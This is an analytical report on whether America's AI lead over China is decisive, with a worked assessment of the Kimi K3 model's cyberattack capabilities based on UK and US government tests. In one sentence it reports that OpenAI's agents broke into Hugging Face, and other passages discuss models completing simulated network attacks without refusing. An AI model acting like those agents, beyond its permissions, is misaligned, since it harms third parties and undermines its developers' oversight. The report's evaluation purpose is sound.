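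A follower can use distillation to copy only a model that it can query. As Chhabra said, distillation "doesn't take you right up to the frontier". This limit matters for the decisive-lead argument because a company can prevent rivals from distilling its best research model by keeping it private, although the company then gives up the revenue from selling it.

Published research also helps followers train better models of their own. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured this effect by training small models with the public methods and text collections available in each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two effects multiply, a developer using only public materials in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the computing power required in 2019, which works out to a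 little over half as much each year as the year before. The exact figures may not hold for frontier models, because the models in the study were far smaller and the tests were fairly easy.

Developers could also stop publishing information that is useful to competitors. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes that keeping some information secret can preserve months of a lead. Pachocki likewise acknowledged that OpenAI's loss record gives competitors a clearer view of its position.

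Theft would close the gap fastest, because a thief who copies a model's parameters has the model immediately. There is little public evidence about such theft. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin's essay for the Asia Society, mentions an accidental leak of the code for Anthropic's programming tool and reports that unauthorised people gained access to Mythos. Neither is a case of a rival state obtaining a frontier model's parameters. As Chhabra points out, a thief would also need enough chips to run the stolen model. With a sixth of the leader's computing power, the thief could run about a sixth as many copies of the model to do research, and a gap would open again unless the thefts continued.

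The third premise is therefore the weakest when a company sells its best model, and much stronger when it keeps that model secret and well guarded.

### From a better model to usable power

Graylin, who has led technology businesses in China and the United States, rejects the idea that the first country to build AGI wins permanently. He sees no end point to the competition, expects competitors to copy any advance, and points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. He puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months, well below CAISI's estimates. The low figure makes his claim that chip controls are failing look stronger than it is, but his argument about deployment doesn't depend on it.

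According to Graylin, the American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for its secret networks. He cites reports that planners of the 2026 operations against Iran used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old. If those reports are right, the delay was longer than the national lead.

Elbaum believes a head start can still be useful if the Pentagon gets models before the public does. He proposes placing defence officials inside AI companies, paying the companies to delay public release, and using the time to adapt the model with fresh military data. A recent executive order already provides for federal access up to 30 days before public release. But if certification takes a year, nobody can use the model on a secret network until 11 months after its public release, even with 30 days of early access. Cutting certification to three months would help more than extending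 early access to 60 days.

A government in a hurry could shorten a bureaucratic delay such as certification, but physical production is harder to rush. If an AI system designed a sensor that could find submerged submarines, someone would still have to build thousands of the sensors, test them at sea and place them across an ocean. Atomic bombs were also slow to produce. In 1947, two years after Hiroshima, the United States had only about a dozen, and its monopoly ended before it had turned them into lasting dominance. Expecting more from an eight-month lead requires a reason to think production would go much faster this time.

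The usual explanation is that AI would speed up the factories too. Chhabra suggests that frontier models could help American defence manufacturers catch up with China's and perhaps overtake them, and says the models already show promise in controlling robots. AI could have this effect over several years, but within a few months factories would still be waiting for machine tools and materials.

Cyberattacks don't have this problem, because the software is the weapon and copies of it cost almost nothing. This makes hacking the most plausible way to turn a short lead into power. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd describe the extreme case of a "wonder weapon", such as a first cyber strike so effective that the victim can't strike back. But hacking is also where the lead has proved shortest. Graylin observes that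 GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, soon performed about as well as Mythos on some hacking tests.

A cyber strike would have to disable the victim's nuclear forces as well, or the attacker would risk a nuclear reply. Graylin considers retaliation inevitable. That may be too confident, because the scenario in which a lead becomes decisive assumes that AI finds a way to prevent retaliation. But no published test comes close to showing such an ability, and UK AISI's simulations involve company networks and industrial controls. A government would also have to be almost certain that its first attempt would succeed before it took the risk.

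Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why people treat models as decisive but give little attention to manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger more asserted than demonstrated. On present evidence, he is right about a lead of a few months. It would be a mistake to extend his conclusion to a lead of several years at an accelerated pace, because such a lead has no precedent.

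### How rivals might respond

A follower might sabotage the leader as well as try to catch up, a possibility the argument so far has left out. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. The state would have reason to act because the rival could dominate everyone else if the bid worked, and would endanger everyone if it lost control of its AI. The state could begin with spying and covert attacks on training runs, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

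If the theory is right, a large lead invites an attack and can't easily become permanent. One difficulty is that research acceleration is gradual, while a nuclear launch is unmistakable. It is unclear whether Beijing should have acted when OpenAI's agents reached 23%, or 46%, or should wait for 90%. A government that doesn't know what level of progress justifies an attack may attack too early or too late. Sabotage also tends to delay a project without ending it. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them.

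Mitre and Predd are more cautious. Besides wonder weapons, they list four other problems, which are shifts in the general balance of power, non-experts who gain the ability to build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability caused by the race itself. They warn that progress on one problem can make another worse. For example, a secret crash programme to get a wonder weapon first might frighten a rival into striking. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Mitre and Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, adds that being first may not be decisive if everyone soon has access to similar models.

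Graylin prefers cooperation. He compares the United States and China to hunters who could catch a stag together or hares separately. He says the United States is pursuing superintelligence, the stag, alone, while China is catching hares by putting ordinary AI to use. In the standard version of this game, a lone hunter can't catch the stag, but an American company might well build superintelligence without China's help, so the comparison doesn't show that going alone must fail. The comparison fits safety better, since neither country can prevent a dangerous AI from being built if the other ignores the problem.

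### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Some people want a developer to have a large lead so that it can slow down to make its models safe without being overtaken. Aschenbrenner also made this argument, and thought it would matter a great deal for safety whether the lead was one or two years or only a month or two.

The amount of time is easy to calculate. If the leader is L months ahead and continues at a fraction s of the follower's pace, the follower draws level after

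T = L / (1 − s) months.

A leader that is eight months ahead can stop completely for eight months, or work at half speed for 16, before the follower catches up. In practice it might have longer, because a follower that depends on distilling the leader's models would also slow down.

OpenAI provided a small example of such a slowdown in the summer of 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it improved security and monitoring. The pause shortened the American lead by at most two weeks. Slowing down can be hard, however. When OpenAI later restricted work on its Astra models, researchers' use of computing power on those models fell by 59% in the workloads it analysed, but they shifted to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline.

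The main objection, which Kahl and Mitre raise, is that competition tempts both sides to cut corners on safety. If a government treats every month of its lead as precious, it will not let anyone use a month for testing, so even a long lead will provide no time for safety. OpenAI says it can't assume that safety work will keep pace with its models' abilities. The race can also shorten the lead, since followers can learn from each advance the leader hurries to release.

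A company that pauses development can't use its country's whole lead without falling behind domestic competitors. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer and one month ahead of OpenAI. If Anthropic pauses for two months, it will still be ahead of the Chinese developer, but it will fall behind OpenAI and lose customers and perhaps staff. American companies could use the full eight months only if they slowed down together.

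Amodei (2026) proposed roughly this in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants to slow the improvement of models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company in the lead. Pachocki has since suggested that companies set common limits based on pretraining loss, and that each company cross a limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

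In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve and describing the drawbacks of limiting loss. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so companies that reached the limit could put more effort into that stage, which has its own safety problems. They could also use the wait to find better training methods and then advance suddenly. A limit on loss alone might therefore delay progress less than it seems to.

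Opponents of a slowdown argue that any slowdown helps Beijing, a view reflected in the title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The size of the benefit would depend on how much American companies slow down. If they worked at 80% of the Chinese pace for a year, they would lose 2.4 months of an eight-month lead. If they stopped completely for a year, they would lose the whole lead and fall four months behind.

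## A full assessment worked through: Kimi K3

When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, many commentators doubted that America still had a lead it could use for safety or anything else. K3 is a good model for a full worked assessment because the British and American governments tested it within a week, and enough has happened since to check the boldest claims.

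### The claims of July 2026

The most quotable claim was Axios' headline, *China just erased America's AI lead*. The article relied mainly on rankings by Arena, a company that evaluates models. K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, building the part of a website that visitors see. In Arena's broader ranking of text answers, K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less. Axios inferred that the US lead, which CAISI had measured in the spring at about eight months, might have collapsed.

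*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) similarly reported that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow that he didn't think anybody "truly knows what's going on". Fedasiuk also wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

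Moonshot AI's own *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* says that K3's overall performance "still trails" Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, also ranked K3 third behind those two and found it comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April, so the United States still led by about three months on the firm's index.

The price advantage depended on the comparison. Artificial Analysis calculated what each model cost per task on its index.

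| Model | Cost per task |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.04 |

K3 cost about half as much as Opus 4.8 but only 10% less than GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked above it. K3 cost almost three times as much as GLM-5.2.

K3's rank didn't last either. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth on the same index, behind newer American models (ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026). In October its successor, K3.1 Pro, overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on that index (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). A ranking therefore reflects both who is ahead and who has released a model recently.

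Washington reacted mostly to how Moonshot had built the model. The White House accused the company of using banned American chips in Thailand and of distilling American models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the researcher Chris McGuire adds that K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. This is only weak evidence of distillation, since a model can pick up the name from Claude's answers on public web pages. Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models.

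### What the two governments found

On July 23, four days before Moonshot published K3's parameters, the two institutes released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had tested K3 on ExploitBench and "The Last Ones". ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, and records how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. "The Last Ones" is the 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

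| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Flaws that gave the model full control of the target | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average steps in "The Last Ones" | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The 76% comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which took it from the institutes' chart.

K3 took full control of none of its 41 targets. Its 32% comes from the credit the benchmark gives for earlier stages, such as making the program crash or reading memory that should be out of reach. K3 may still be able to take control occasionally. If it could do so with one flaw in 20, it would fail on all 41 about 12% of the time.

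K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting this work. As in CAISI's capability tests of GLM-5.2, the American models ran without their outer safeguards.

CAISI also gave K3 an overall score for hacking ability, but that score rests on ExploitBench alone, because the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests the institutes could run. Other models' scores draw on a larger and more varied set of tasks. K3's score therefore has a wider margin of error, and it mostly reflects skill at attacking one component of one browser. McGuire takes the assessment to mean that K3 was about six months behind in hacking. That is plausible, but it would be safer to say that K3 was about six months behind on these tests.

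### Well behind the frontier and still able to attack

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 performed "significantly below" the leading models but could still attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" without human help once someone had given it access.

Suppose a gang has access to 50 networks as poorly defended as the simulated one and tries once to take control of each. With the best American model and no safeguards, it would take control of 35. With K3, it would still take control of five if the model succeeds one time in ten.

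Whether K3 can break into a network depends on that network, not on how far K3 is behind other models. A better American model would widen the gap without protecting any of the five companies. Monitoring for intruders, which nobody does in the simulation, would make them safer, and K3 might then fail against all five.

One success in ten also gives only a rough estimate of how often K3 succeeds. It shows that K3 can complete the attack, but the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so the gang might take over no networks or more than 20.

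### Less warning than the average lag

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete "The Last Ones", on April 7, 2026. K3, the first open-weight model reported to complete it, became available as a service 100 days later and as a download 111 days later. Defenders therefore had a little over three and a half months before the weights could be downloaded, which is shorter than the usual lag of four to seven months.

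Both ends of this interval depend partly on luck. Opus 4.6, which came out in February, failed all ten of its attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten about 35% of the time, so Opus 4.6 may have been as capable as K3. The average number of steps completed supports this, at 16 for Opus 4.6 and 17 for K3. By that measure, K3 was about five months behind, which is a normal lag.

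The average is better for judging how fast Chinese developers are catching up. The first success matters more to defenders, because attackers can repeat an attempt until it works and need only the most capable model they can get. Defenders who planned for five and a half months, the middle of the usual range, would have been almost two months late.

### Testing the successor

UK AISI said in July that it intended to test K3 again once the parameters were public, but its published follow-up covers K3.1 Pro, which came out in October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes that model as K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which developers improve a finished base model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot also said it had removed hacking data before releasing the parameters.

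K3.1 Pro turned out to be very good at hacking. On December 8, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model from June, on new simulated networks with stronger security. On one network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither solved the hardest network, Zero Energy, which two newer OpenAI models had already solved. The differences between K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 are too small to show which is better.

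K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of the tasks, and UK AISI didn't need to modify it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42 to run. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker who succeeds three times in ten would pay about $140 per success.

These results complicate an explanation that The Decoder had offered for K3's weakness in July. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, and Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, K3 would have had few hacking answers to learn from. That may be right, but with more post-training, the same base model matched Mythos 5 on these networks just over three months later. Either the missing hacking data made little difference, or the model would have been even more capable with it.

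UK AISI concluded that the lag had stayed roughly the same while the abilities available to everyone had increased. This is also a reason to date any finding about K3.

### Findings for the four consequences

The percentages below are judgements, but they commit an analyst to something that later evidence can contradict.

| Consequence | Finding | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
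| Misuse | K3 lets a competent criminal group automate attacks on small, weakly defended networks to which it already has access | 85% | K3 failing against networks with ordinary alarms |
| Misuse | K3 noticeably increased the total damage from cybercrime in 2026 | 15% | Investigators tracing many attacks to K3 |
| Harm to users | K3 is no riskier for a firm to use than other leading open-weight models | 60% | Hijacking rates for K3 and its competitors in the same software |
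| Economic and military power | K3 alone did not change the balance between the United States and China | 90% | Chinese firms or forces doing valuable work with K3 that earlier models couldn't do |
| Lasting advantage | American companies can't make a lead of a few months permanent while they sell their best models | 75% | A lag that keeps growing although Chinese developers release models on schedule |

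The two findings on misuse differ so much because the first concerns ability and the second concerns added damage. K3 was a real improvement on GLM-5.2, but it was the best open model for hacking for only about a month, until Zhipu published GLM-5.3.

K3 is also hard to run privately. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even a version compressed to half a byte per parameter would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than 40 of the best gaming graphics cards can hold. A state or a rich gang can rent suitable machines, but a teenager can't run it at home, and if he paid for an online service, its operator could ban him. The two institutes tested only hacking, so neither finding covers biological weapons.

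The finding on harm to users has the lowest confidence because the evidence is thin. The missing safeguards mostly endanger other people, so they are weak evidence of the risk to a firm that uses K3. Artificial Analysis found that K3 answered 46% of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge, up from 33% for its predecessor, K2.6. But when K3 didn't answer correctly, it gave a false answer 51% of the time instead of declining to answer, up from 39%. Overall, K3 gave false answers to about 28% of the questions and K2.6 to about 26%, so a user would get slightly more errors from K3 despite its better score.

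Tests of political slant also need to cover the right languages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on another family of open models, includes K3 in 88 chat safety tasks, all in English. These tasks would miss a slant like Kimi K2 Thinking's, which was much stronger in Chinese.

The new evidence on dependence is that Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, up from $4 for K2.6. A firm that had downloaded K2.6 could ignore the increase, but one that wanted K3's abilities through Moonshot's service had to pay it.

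Confidence is highest on national power because one model can do little to change it in five months. Firms need time to put the model to use, and nothing public shows either army using it. K3 also costs 23 times as much per task as V4 Pro, which makes it a poor choice for the routine work that most firms would automate first. McGuire points out that K3 needs advanced chips, almost all of them American, and concludes that China is becoming more reliant on American technology. But DeepSeek reportedly trained V4 on Huawei chips, which suggests the opposite, so K3 alone can't settle the question.

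On lasting advantage, K3 shows that a follower can stay within months of the leaders while they improve quickly. Moonshot also reports that an early version of K3 did most of the work of optimising kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on AI chips. AI was speeding up research at a follower too, which weakens the argument that it does so only for the leader. But if Moonshot learned from Fable 5, it learned from a model that was on sale. Whether a follower could keep up with a company that keeps its best model private remains untested, and this is the main reason for stopping at 75%.

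### Checking against the attacks of autumn 2026

Attacks increased after the summer, as would be expected if open-weight models had made hacking easier. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, or fewer than seven a day. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026).

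The timing fits several other explanations as well as it fits K3. GLM-5.3 was also available to download by September. The NCSC blames attack software built for authorised security tests, which criminals combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (people who sell access to models). Because the same software can run with different models, a gang's victims would probably see much the same thing whether it used K3 or a resold Claude account. A gang looking for a cheap open model also had better options than K3.

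K3.1 Pro can't have contributed to the Japanese figures, because Moonshot released it a week after the period they cover. The reports count only breaches that companies noticed and disclosed, and a breach reported in October may have begun earlier. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but it is unclear how many would have happened without it.

The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new kind of capability. The attacks had changed in speed, scale, persistence and cost. In SaferAI's formula, that suggests an increase mainly in the number of attackers and attempts, while tests like ExploitBench measure the chance that an attempt succeeds. A cheap model with mediocre scores on such tests could therefore have contributed more to the increase than K3 did.

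Even the trend was unclear until recently. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that on November 3, officials said experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws discovered. This is compatible with the warning three weeks later, because criminals can attack more often through old weaknesses while mostly ignoring new ones.

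To attribute the rise to one model, investigators would need direct evidence, such as K3's files on a seized server or a hosting company's records of the requests. They would also have to show that the attackers couldn't have done the same with GLM-5.2. Until then, the attacks support the claim that AI is making cybercrime more common, but they should barely change the 15% estimate for K3.

### Three conclusions, reworded

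The headline "China just erased America's AI lead" doesn't specify an ability and presents a ranking as a permanent change. A better version would be "In July 2026, Kimi K3 scored about the same on general tests as American models from the spring, but it was behind two newer ones and much further behind in hacking."

Defenders could have less than six months to prepare even if America is six months ahead in hacking, as one might infer from McGuire's estimate. The lag is an average, so some abilities arrive sooner, and the abilities it measures may already be months old. A defender could write: "Open-weight models usually match the hacking skills of closed ones after four to seven months, but one completed a simulated network attack less than four months after the first closed model did. We should plan to finish urgent repairs within three months of a closed model's release."

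The headline of Martin's article, "Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking," leaves out qualifications that the article supplies, but many people will read only the headline. An accurate version would be: "In simulated company networks without active defenders, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which is six months old. Neither could break into a harder network that newer OpenAI models had already solved."
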